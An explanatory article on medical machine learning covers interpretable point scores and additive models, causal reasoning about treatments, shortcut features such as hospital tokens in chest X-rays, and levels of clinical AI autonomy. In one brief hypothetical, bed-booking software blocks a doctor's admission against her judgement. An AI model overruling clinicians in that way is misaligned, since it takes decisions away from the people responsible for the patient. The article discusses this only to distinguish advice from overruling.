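# Interpretable and causal features in medical machine learning, and whether AI should inform or overrule clinicians

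## What do "interpretable", "causal" and "participatory" mean in medical AI?

Medical machine learning uses computer programs to find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to new ones, usually to diagnose a disease, predict the course of an illness or choose a treatment. An earlier program for advising doctors, MYCIN (1972), diagnosed blood infections using about 450 rules that people had entered by hand. *Introduction to Machine Learning for Physicians* (Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt, 2022) explains that machine learning programs instead derive their rules from large sets of data. This means that a program can be built without anyone writing its rules or understanding them.

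People have responded to that worry with three demands. The first is that a model should be interpretable, so that a clinician can follow how it reaches its output. The second is that it should be causal, relying on causes of the outcome and not on things that merely accompany it. The third is that AI should be participatory, which means that clinicians help to build it and it contributes to their decisions without taking them over. People who want one of these often want all three, and they tend not to distinguish the terms clearly.

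### One patient and one model

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a temperature of 38.6°C. Her blood oxygen is 90%, and the doctor hears crackles at the base of one lung. She could have pneumonia, an infection of the lung tissue, or heart failure, which lets fluid build up in the lungs.

The hospital has a risk model for such cases. Its inputs are *features*, the pieces of information that a model uses to reach its output, and there are four of them (the numbers are as invented as Ruth):

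- age over 65: 1 point
- temperature above 38°C: 1 point
- crackles on one side: 1 point
- blood oxygen below 92%: 2 points

The odds that a patient with no points has pneumonia are 1 to 20, and each point doubles the odds. Ruth has five points, so her odds are 32 to 20, a probability of 32/52, or about 62%. The doctor uses that number to decide whether to order an X-ray, start antibiotics or look for something else.

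The points came from *training data*, the records of several thousand earlier patients, each with the four features and a label of "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A learning algorithm searched for the points that best fitted the labels. The hospital then tried the model on *test data*, the records of patients not used in the training.

Suppose the test data held 1,000 patients, 200 of them with pneumonia, and the hospital counts any probability above 30% as an alarm. The model raises an alarm for 170 of the 200 patients with pneumonia. That share, 85%, is its *sensitivity*. It raises no alarm for 640 of the 800 patients without pneumonia. That share, 80%, is its *specificity*. Even so, only about half of the alarms are correct, because 170 are true and 160 are false. A lower alarm threshold would catch more cases of pneumonia but also raise more false alarms.

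*AUC* does not depend on the alarm level. It is the share of all possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without in which the patient with pneumonia has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the count is 144,000 out of the 160,000 pairs here, the AUC is 0.9. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. AUC measures only ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged, even though Ruth's 62% would become 31%.

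### Reading a model, and reading an account of one

Ruth's doctor can check this model by hand. If the low oxygen reading came from a loose finger clip, the doctor subtracts two points and the probability drops to 29%, just under the alarm level. Here, an *interpretable model* means one whose whole calculation a person can follow, so it needs no separate explanation.

Now suppose the hospital replaces the score with a neural network that passes Ruth's chest X-ray through millions of learned weights and also gives 62%. This network is a black box, a term that *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses both for models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models. By that definition, Ruth's four-line score would also become a black box if a company sold it and kept the points secret.

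A black box can come with a *post-hoc explanation*, which a second method produces afterwards. One such method covers the X-ray patch by patch, records how far the output falls each time, and colours the patches that mattered most. The doctor gets a heat map with, for example, a bright spot at the base of the right lung. The map shows where the network was sensitive but not what finding the network detected there, and several conditions can cause a shadow in that spot. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad habits and that the way forward is to design models that are interpretable from the start. For images, one attempt at this is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named clinical concepts and then computes its output from them.

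A simple formula is interpretable only if its features are readable too. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about diagnosis codes. Hospitals record illnesses using the International Classification of Diseases, whose American clinical version has around 70,000 codes. One common method compresses a patient's codes into 1,024 numbers, none of which stands for anything a doctor could name, so even a linear regression on them would be hard to interpret. The alternative is to sort the codes into named groups of illnesses (a widely used index has 31). A doctor can read these groups at a glance, but they don't distinguish mild from severe disease within a group.

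### Three questions about cause

A feature can be readable without being a cause. A *causal feature* influences the outcome, so that changing it would change the outcome. Three of Ruth's four features (fever, crackles and low oxygen) are instead effects of pneumonia. Paracetamol would lower her temperature, cutting her score to four points and her predicted probability to 44%, but it would not treat the infection. This does little harm in diagnosis, because doctors have always reasoned from effects back to causes. Whether a feature is causal also depends on the outcome. Low oxygen does not cause pneumonia, but it can contribute to a patient's death from it.

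The distinction starts to bite when the question becomes what to do. Say the X-ray confirms pneumonia and the doctor must choose between antibiotics through a drip and antibiotics as tablets. Here are 1,000 invented earlier patients, with the number who died:

| Illness | Drip | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (400 patients) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild (600 patients) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
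| All | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | 50 of 600 (8.3%) |

In the bottom row, patients on the drip died almost twice as often as those not on it. P(Y | X) denotes this kind of association, the probability of outcome Y among patients in whom we observe X. It is a good basis for prediction, because someone who knows only that a patient is on a drip should put the risk of death at 15.5%.

*What would happen if we intervened?* The bottom row is no guide here, because doctors gave the drip mostly to the sickest patients. Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them. A causal diagram makes the problem visible. It has a node for each factor and an arrow from each cause to its effect:

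severity → drip  
severity → death  
drip → death

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if we set X ourselves, for everyone, whatever would otherwise have decided it. In the diagram, do(X) deletes every arrow that points into X. Here the arrow from severity to drip disappears, and the calculation has to weight each severity group by its share of all patients instead of its share of those who happened to get the drip:

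P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z of the confounder Z

For the drip, that gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%, and for tablets, 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 4% = 14.4%. So the drip, which looked nearly twice as deadly, lowers the risk of death by about five percentage points compared with tablets, a difference called the average *treatment effect*.

The calculation depends on the diagram being right. It assumes that severity is the only confounder and that the hospital recorded it accurately, and the data in the table can't prove either assumption. Someone who knows the medicine has to decide which arrows to draw and which to leave out. A randomised trial avoids this problem by physically carrying out do(X), assigning treatment by chance so that severity can't influence who receives it.

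Ruth was severely ill, had the drip and lived. Whether she would have died on tablets is a counterfactual question, meaning that it is about what would have happened to one person under a treatment she did not get. In the severe group, the drip cuts deaths from 30 in 100 to 20 in 100. Of every 100 patients, it might save ten and harm nobody, or it might save thirty and kill twenty others who would have lived on tablets. Both possibilities produce the same death rates. Even a flawless trial comparing the drip with tablets could not distinguish them, because each patient gets only one of the treatments.

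### Two ways of taking part

*Participatory AI* has two senses. In one, clinicians help build the system. They might tell the developers of Ruth's model that finger clips come loose, or that an alarm level of 30% would set off more alarms than the night shift could handle. In the other, the system's output contributes to a decision that the clinician makes. A white paper from the University of York and its partners recommends both, according to Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds*. It says clinicians should be fully involved in design and development. In the underlying research, which examined six decision-support tools, clinicians preferred a tool that highlighted relevant data, such as risk scores, to one that recommended a treatment.

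*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two usual workflows, both of which leave the decision to the doctor. In a sequential workflow, Ruth's doctor forms a view before seeing the 62%, then reconsiders. In a concurrent workflow, the number is on the screen from the beginning.

A clinician *overrides* AI when she sets its output aside, as when Ruth's doctor notices swollen ankles, decides on heart failure and ignores the 62%. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) treats the capacity to accept, modify or override a suggestion as part of physician autonomy. AI *overrules* a clinician when its output takes effect against her judgement. This would happen if the doctor wanted to admit Ruth but the bed-booking software blocked the admission because Ruth's score was too low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute,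 Britain's national institute for data science and AI, propose that AI should take part in clinical decisions without overruling the clinician in this sense.

Overruling is also different from acting alone. Software that books a follow-up scan while no clinician is looking contradicts nobody.

### A scale of autonomy

How much a system may do alone is a matter of degree. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divide it into five levels. Applied to Ruth, the levels might look like this:

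| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software gathers Ruth's old blood results and X-rays on one screen |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It gives 62% and suggests antibiotics |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the antibiotic order, which goes nowhere until the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It books her follow-up X-ray under a standing protocol, without anyone approving her case |
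| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It runs her treatment at home and revises the plan as her condition changes |

Liu and Liu define two of the boundaries closely. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that a computer system can carry out, and a human must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. A doctor who clicks through forty orders without reading them has not met that condition. At A3, this case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, draws the same line, noting that drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve involves a different level of agency from placing an order autonomously. The boundary between A0 and A1 is less clear, and a risk score with no advice attached could arguably go on either side.

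A level belongs to a task and an action within a particular workflow, and not to a product. The same software could be at A1 for Ruth's antibiotics and at A3 for her follow-up X-ray. Nor is the scale a ladder that every hospital ought to climb. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional, and they say that their worked cases do not establish that delegated action is safe. (Pan and colleagues, who share two authors with the scale, also sort tasks into numbered tiers, but their numbers mean something else. Their tier 0 is the strictest and holds what nobody may delegate, such as a final diagnosis or a chemotherapy dose.)

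UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, appears to be an existing example of A3. According to the summary from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, the clinician sets the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose, and the software computes the patient's insulin instructions within those settings. The law firm McGuireWoods dates the clearance letter to 23 December 2025. A4 remains a plan. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who has joined an AI company reports that the US government is soliciting proposals for AI that would manage heart failure events independently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which uses its own three-level scale, finds that no current system fully reaches the top level, where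 an agent runs a clinical workflow from start to finish.

### Why the three ideas travel together

People usually want all three for practical reasons. A right to override is of little use to a doctor who can't tell when to use it, and she can tell more easily if she can see that the 62% relies on a doubtful oxygen reading. She also has to decide whether and how to treat, so she needs to know what the treatment would change.

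The three properties may help one another, but none guarantees another. Ruth's point score is fully interpretable, but most of its features are effects rather than causes. A large neural network could estimate P(death | do(drip)) from hundreds of measurements, account for every relevant confounder, and still be impossible for a person to follow. If a doctor glances at a black box's estimate of 62% and is free to ignore it, the AI is participatory in the second sense but not interpretable. UpDoc computes doses from settings that a clinician chose and can read, but patients receive its instructions without a clinician approving them that day.

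## Why can an accurate medical model rest on the wrong features?

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find out which patients with pneumonia could safely be treated at home. Home treatment would cost less and be more comfortable for patients with mild illness. The researchers planned to use a model to predict each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home.

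Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight did well. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

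One of the eight was a list of if-then rules that a program had derived from the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by team member Rich Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that according to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors believe that asthma makes death from pneumonia more likely.

The 1997 paper lists asthma among its 46 variables but does not mention this rule, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 when they trained a new model on data from the same 14,199 patients.

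### How good care made asthma look safe

The team asked its doctors about the rule. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that they thought it over and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Their explanation runs like this:

1. A patient with asthma arrives with pneumonia. The doctors consider the combination dangerous and admit her, often straight to intensive care.
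2. The intensive care works so well that patients like her die less often than other pneumonia patients.
3. The training data contain her asthma and her survival. They don't contain the intensive care, because the features describe patients as they were around the time of admission.
4. The learning algorithm finds that asthma goes with survival, and lowers the predicted risk of anyone who has it.

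Intensive care may be only part of the explanation. Caruana adds in his slides for *Transparent ML* (2017) that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Either way, the low death rate came from how people responded to the asthma, not from the asthma itself.

A model can fit its data correctly and still give dangerous advice. For example, a hypothetical hospital has treated 10,000 patients with pneumonia, and we assume that the patients in intensive care and on the ordinary ward were equally ill, apart from their asthma.

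| Deaths | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma (1,000 patients) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 11 of 100 (11%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| No asthma (9,000 patients) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 405 of 9,000 (4.5%) |

Asthma doubles the risk of death in intensive care and more than doubles it on the ward. But a model whose only feature is asthma can fit only the death rates in the right-hand column, so it predicts 2% for patients with asthma and 4.5% for the rest. Those predictions are correct. If doctors treat another 1,000 patients with asthma as before, about 20 will die.

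Now the hospital starts sending home every patient whose predicted risk is below 3%, which means all the patients with asthma and nobody else. If they do no better at home than on the ordinary ward, at least 110 of every 1,000 will die instead of 20. The model's 2% was the risk for people with asthma who mostly got intensive care, and the new policy removes that care.

One remedy is to add the missing information, the level of care, to the model. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues point out in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) that the model may then associate asthma with higher risk. This amounts to comparing patients within a column of the table. But the doctor in the emergency department has not yet chosen the level of care. She wants to know what each choice would lead to, which is a question about treatment effects.

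The Pittsburgh team could have repaired its neural networks, such as by removing asthma from the features or retraining without asthma patients, but it decided not to use them at all. Since the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks had almost certainly learned it too, and nobody could inspect them to find out what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive treatment, and a network might therefore recommend sending them home.

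The team chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. It had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the team could correct this by changing one visible weight. The worry about other patterns was reasonable. In the 2015 model, an additive model that graphs each feature's effect, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they present this as something still to investigate.

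### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model that analyzes images can pick up features that, unlike asthma, have nothing to do with the patient's body. Such a feature is a *shortcut*, meaning it predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of providers in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). They trained neural networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing.

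The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the new Mount Sinai and NIH images were tested separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so it did better on the two sets together than on either one alone.

AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with the disease above a patient without it. In the combined test set, roughly three quarters of these pairs consisted of a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and a patient without it from the NIH. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, the AUC was 0.861.

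A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the tokens would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

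This shows that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital, not that it did. So the researchers ran an experiment. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of each group as a whole, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. Three of the five groups gave these results:

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
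|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. That is hard to explain unless the network was inferring the diagnosis from the hospital. The size of the loss is less certain, because Indiana contributed only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. Networks trained on a single source did only slightly worse there (0.802 to 0.756 for the one trained on Mount Sinai X-rays), a drop that chance could explain.

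Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified which of the two each of 6,254 test images came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images.

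Mixed sources were a problem in Covid-19 research too. One model's accuracy on CT scans dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% in a test across datasets, according to *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021). If a dataset's infected patients come from one place and its uninfected patients from another, a model can predict the diagnosis from anything that identifies the place.

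The networks Zech and colleagues trained are old. They had about seven million parameters and worked on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so we can't infer from their results how often current imaging or language models rely on shortcuts. But the shortcut came from the data, so a much larger model fitted to the same mixture of hospitals would also score better by recognising the hospital.

### Features that record what doctors did

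Hospital records describe both patients and the people looking after them. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors commonly measure it only when they think a heart attack is likely, so the presence of a result, whatever its value, is evidence of what the doctor suspected.

Suppose a hospital measures troponin in 100 of its 1,000 emergency patients, and 30 of those 100 are having a heart attack. A model that treats the tested patients as a random sample will start from a risk of 30%. A second hospital tests 500 of its 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 500 are having a heart attack, but the model would predict 150. The biology is the same in both hospitals, and only the habit of ordering the test differs. The timing of an order, which Agniel and colleagues studied in 2018, can also be informative, because a blood test at three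 in the morning often means that someone was worried about the patient.

Using such features isn't always a mistake. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days of going home. Its AUC was 0.78 on 100,823 patients from the following year, and its strongest features were counts of earlier visits. One patient with a predicted probability of 93% had 40 hospital visits on record, including 19 inpatient stays in the last 12 months. We can tell from that history that the patient will probably return, even without a causal theory.

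A model's predictions can become unreliable when the practice behind a feature changes. The same model gives newborns a lower risk of readmission, partly because hospitals don't discharge a newborn who seems to be in danger. If a hospital began sending babies home a day earlier to free up beds, the model would still give them the same low risk, even though that reason no longer held.

Features of this kind can be hard even to recognise. In the pneumonia data, which date from the 1980s, most patients have a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues found that a zero lowers the predicted risk, and they suggest that doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy. But Cooper and colleagues note that the database records both missing and normal values as zero, with no way to tell them apart. The low risk could therefore reflect either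 a doctor's judgement or healthy kidneys.

In the extreme case, the record already reveals what the model is supposed to predict. Ghassemi and colleagues imagine a model that predicts death in hospital using all data up to the moment of death. It could learn to predict death whenever staff have turned off the ventilator in the past hour, which often follows a family's decision to end treatment. The model would be very accurate but useless. They describe a similar danger in models that read entire records, because the notes may already contain a doctor's early guess at the diagnosis. A language model could repeat that guess and appear to have made the diagnosis itself.

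### Predicting the wrong thing

Even a model with sensible features can go wrong if its target is not what people care about. Say a health service wants to offer extra nursing visits to the patients who need them most. Need is hard to measure, so the developers train a model to predict next year's costs instead. Two patients have equally severe heart failure. One lives near the hospital and costs £12,000 a year, while the other lives two hours away, rarely gets to a clinic and costs £4,000. The model predicts both figures perfectly, and the nursing visits go to the first patient. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a real case in which cost was used as a measure of need.

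Diagnosis labels can also mislead, though less obviously. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a billing code for pneumonia could mean only that someone checked the patient for it. Similarly, in the X-ray study, Zech and colleagues used a program to label the Mount Sinai images from the radiologists' reports, and it counted an image as positive if the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two sources were stricter. So part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may come from different definitions of pneumonia, which the network also learned to exploit.

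The Pittsburgh researchers knew that their target was a substitute. They wanted to know who would be safe at home, but everyone in their data had been in hospital. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) therefore called the model's two outputs "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient therapy" and "admit". They also point out that a patient can survive without recovering well. Cooper and colleagues state that the project had to assume a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption could be false for people with asthma in particular.

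### Why the test data did not reveal it

All of these models passed, or could have passed, the usual check on test data that developers set aside at random. This check can catch a model that has memorised its training data, but not one that relies on a misleading pattern equally present in the training and test data.

A model that relies on the wrong features can still test well if the test data share the flaws of the training data. The 4,352 test patients in the pneumonia project came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care, so treating asthma as protective improved a model's test score. In the X-ray study, the test images carried the same metal tokens, and in the troponin example, the test patients have the same doctors with the same habits. Similarly, a model that predicts cost is tested on how well it predicts cost.

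Testing a model under a *distribution shift*, meaning on patients or practices that differ from those in the training data, can expose some wrong features but not all. The Indiana test exposed the hospital shortcut this way. But the pneumonia data already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and still contained the asthma pattern, presumably because doctors everywhere take asthma seriously. Zech and colleagues raise a similar concern about collapsed lungs. Doctors treat these with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could do well in every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss a patient who has just arrived and doesn't have one yet. Testing at a new hospital also wouldn't reveal that a model predicts the wrong target if that hospital used the same label.

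A more direct test is to let the model influence care and measure the outcomes. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to send patients home at random, since some would need hospital care. They proposed randomising doctors instead, giving only some of them the model's advice, and comparing deaths, serious illness and the number of patients treated at home. This would test the model together with the doctors using it. If those doctors ignored its advice about asthma, the advice would not harm their patients, and the trial could fail to reveal the bad rule.

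## How are models built so that a doctor can read every feature, and what does that cost?

In the pneumonia project, people found the asthma rule by reading it, and no test on stored data would have revealed it. But logistic regression, the readable model the team chose, gives each feature a single weight. A rise in temperature from 34°C to 35°C therefore has to change the score by the same amount, and in the same direction, as a rise from 40°C to 41°C, even though very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Caruana and colleagues report that on one of the project's datasets, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77 and a neural network had an AUC of 0.86.

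Researchers have since improved readable models in two ways. Additive models replace each weight with a curve, which makes them more flexible. Point scores use only a few features and give each a whole number of points, so a doctor can add them up without a computer.

### A curve for every feature

A generalized additive model has this form:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death. The function g turns that probability into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because any sum of these converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant b sets the general level of risk. Each f is a curve that converts one feature, such as age, into an amount to add to or subtract from the log-odds. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is a logistic regression.

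In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, age changes the log-odds of death by about −0.25 for patients under 50 and by about +0.35 for those 85 and over. That difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If a 45-year-old has a 10% risk, an 87-year-old with the same findings has about a 17% risk.

Caruana and colleagues fitted the curves by *boosting*, which builds them up in many small steps. In outline, with invented numbers, it works like this:

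1. Start with every curve flat at zero, so that the model gives every patient the average risk, say 10%.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted risk from what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival). A positive error means that the prediction was too low.
3. Take one feature, such as age, and find the cut that best separates positive errors from negative ones. Suppose it falls at 75. Of the third of patients who are older, 16% died, and of the rest, 7%. The average errors are then +0.06 and −0.03.
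4. Raise the age curve slightly above 75 and lower it slightly below.
5. Recompute the errors, move on to the next feature, and go round all the features again and again.

Each step uses only one feature, so the steps for age add up to a single curve. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients and averaged the results. The error bars on each graph show the spread among the 100 versions.

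A sum of separate curves can't represent that fast breathing might matter more at age 80 than at 30. The researchers therefore added pairwise terms, which depend on two features and which a doctor can view as a heat map. The program first fits the single curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and keeps as many as improve predictions on patients held back from training. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and the pneumonia model kept ten of them, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs.

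Some of those graphs reflect how the database recorded values as well as how pneumonia affects patients. The heart-rate curve is high for very slow and very fast hearts but nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. As with blood urea nitrogen, the database apparently stored normal values as zero, and 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. If a hospital entered a patient's actual heart rate of 72, the model would assign it a risk based on no data. Someone who looks at the graph can catch this problem before the model is used.

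A clinician who distrusts a curve can delete or redraw it. Redrawing it requires a new number, which has to come from medical judgement if the data are misleading. Deleting it may leave part of the pattern in related features. For instance, if the asthma curve is deleted, part of its effect may remain in the curve for wheezing, which is one of the 46 features, because many people who wheeze have asthma.

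These are the AUCs on the two tasks in the 2015 paper:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

So using the curves didn't measurably reduce accuracy, but it didn't improve much on the black boxes either. Only about 470 of the pneumonia test patients can have died, and with so few deaths, a gap of 0.01 may well be due to chance. The table also has no neural network, but the one from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model.

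The additive model takes time to read. A careful doctor can read 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission data have thousands of features.

### Points that a doctor can add up

Doctors can't add up 56 curves at a bedside. They have long used short point scores instead, often made by hand. For example, a panel of experts chose both the items and the points for CHADS₂, a well-known score for stroke risk. Another common method is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers.

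Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can make its predicted risks much less accurate, even when its AUC barely changes. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, compared several methods on 961 mammography records, allowing at most five features. One standard method scales up the weights until the largest is 5 and then rounds them. The resulting score had an AUC of 0.846, slightly better than the 0.843 of the researchers' own method, but its predicted risks were off by 16.2 percentage points on average, against 5.0 for theirs. Scaling up the weights hardly affects the ranking of patients, which is what AUC measures, but it pushes the probabilities towards the extremes. For example, log-odds of 2 mean a risk of 88%, and doubling them to 4 raises it to 98%. Rounding without scaling removes any feature whose weight is smaller than 0.5, because that weight becomes zero.

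Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, chooses the whole numbers directly. It looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of features used)

where sᵢ is the total score of patient i, including a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The points must be whole numbers, usually between −5 and 5. The first part penalises confident mistakes. A patient with a total of 2 has a predicted risk of 88%. If the outcome occurs, that patient adds 0.13 to the sum, and if it doesn't, 2.13. The second part charges a fee, C, for every feature, so a feature stays in the score only if it improves the fit by more than that.

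Ten features with eleven possible values each give about 26 billion combinations. To avoid trying them all, the program divides them into groups and calculates a limit for each group that no score in it can beat. It does this with little computation by replacing the curved penalty function with flat planes that touch it from below. If a group's limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the whole group. Once no remaining group could contain a better score, the program has proved that its score is the best one the rules allow.

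When a short score does badly, developers usually can't tell whether the data don't support a short score or rounding ruined a good one. With that proof, they know that the rules they set caused the poor performance.

### A worked example: seizures in intensive care

Daniel, another invented patient, is 58 and in intensive care with a brain injury. He is not waking up, and he may be having seizures with no visible signs. An electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would show them, but round-the-clock recording needs expensive equipment and trained staff, so his doctors have to decide how long to monitor him.

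The 2HELPS2B score was built to answer that, using RiskSLIM on 5,427 recordings. Its six items, in simplified wording, apply to Daniel like this:

| Item | Points | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side, or independently on both | 1 | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 | 0 |
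| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 | 1 |
| Very brief rhythmic bursts that may be small seizures | 2 | 0 |

Daniel has three points. Adding the score's constant of −3 gives log-odds of zero, which means a predicted seizure risk of 50%. Each further point would multiply his odds by e, about 2.7.

Suppose a neurologist decides on a second look that the sharp waves came from a loose electrode. Daniel's score is now 2, and his seizure risk is 27%. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) recommends recording for at least 24 hours if the score is 2 or more, 12 hours if it is 1, and only the first hour if it is 0, so the plan doesn't change. If the report of an earlier seizure also turned out to be wrong, his score would fall to 1 and the recommended recording time to 12 hours. The doctor can work this out by hand.

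Struck and colleagues checked the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals:

| Score | Predicted risk | Patients who had a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 93% |

The AUC fell from 0.819 in the original data to 0.804 in new patients, which is a small drop for a test on new patients. The score's predictions were slightly low at every level from 1 upwards. The study also used old records, and the researchers treated any unrecorded finding as absent.

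*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the score outside the setting it came from, using 670 ordinary EEGs from a hospital in Taiwan, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. The rate of seizures in the following day rose from 12% with a score of one to 100% with a score of four or more, though only five recordings scored that high. A history of seizures was by far the most common source of points, present in 44% of recordings, while no EEG item appeared in more than about 12%. The score at that hospital therefore depended largely on seizure history, which doctors can learn without an EEG.

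### Letting an AI agent look for the features

Both kinds of model need a list of features to start from, but much of what doctors know about a patient is in written notes, which contain no fixed list. Even "smoking" could mean that a patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to stop.

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco, that uses a language model to search notes for features. Each feature is a yes/no question, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The final model is a short weighted sum of the answers. Doctors don't need the language model to use it, since they can answer the five questions at the bedside.

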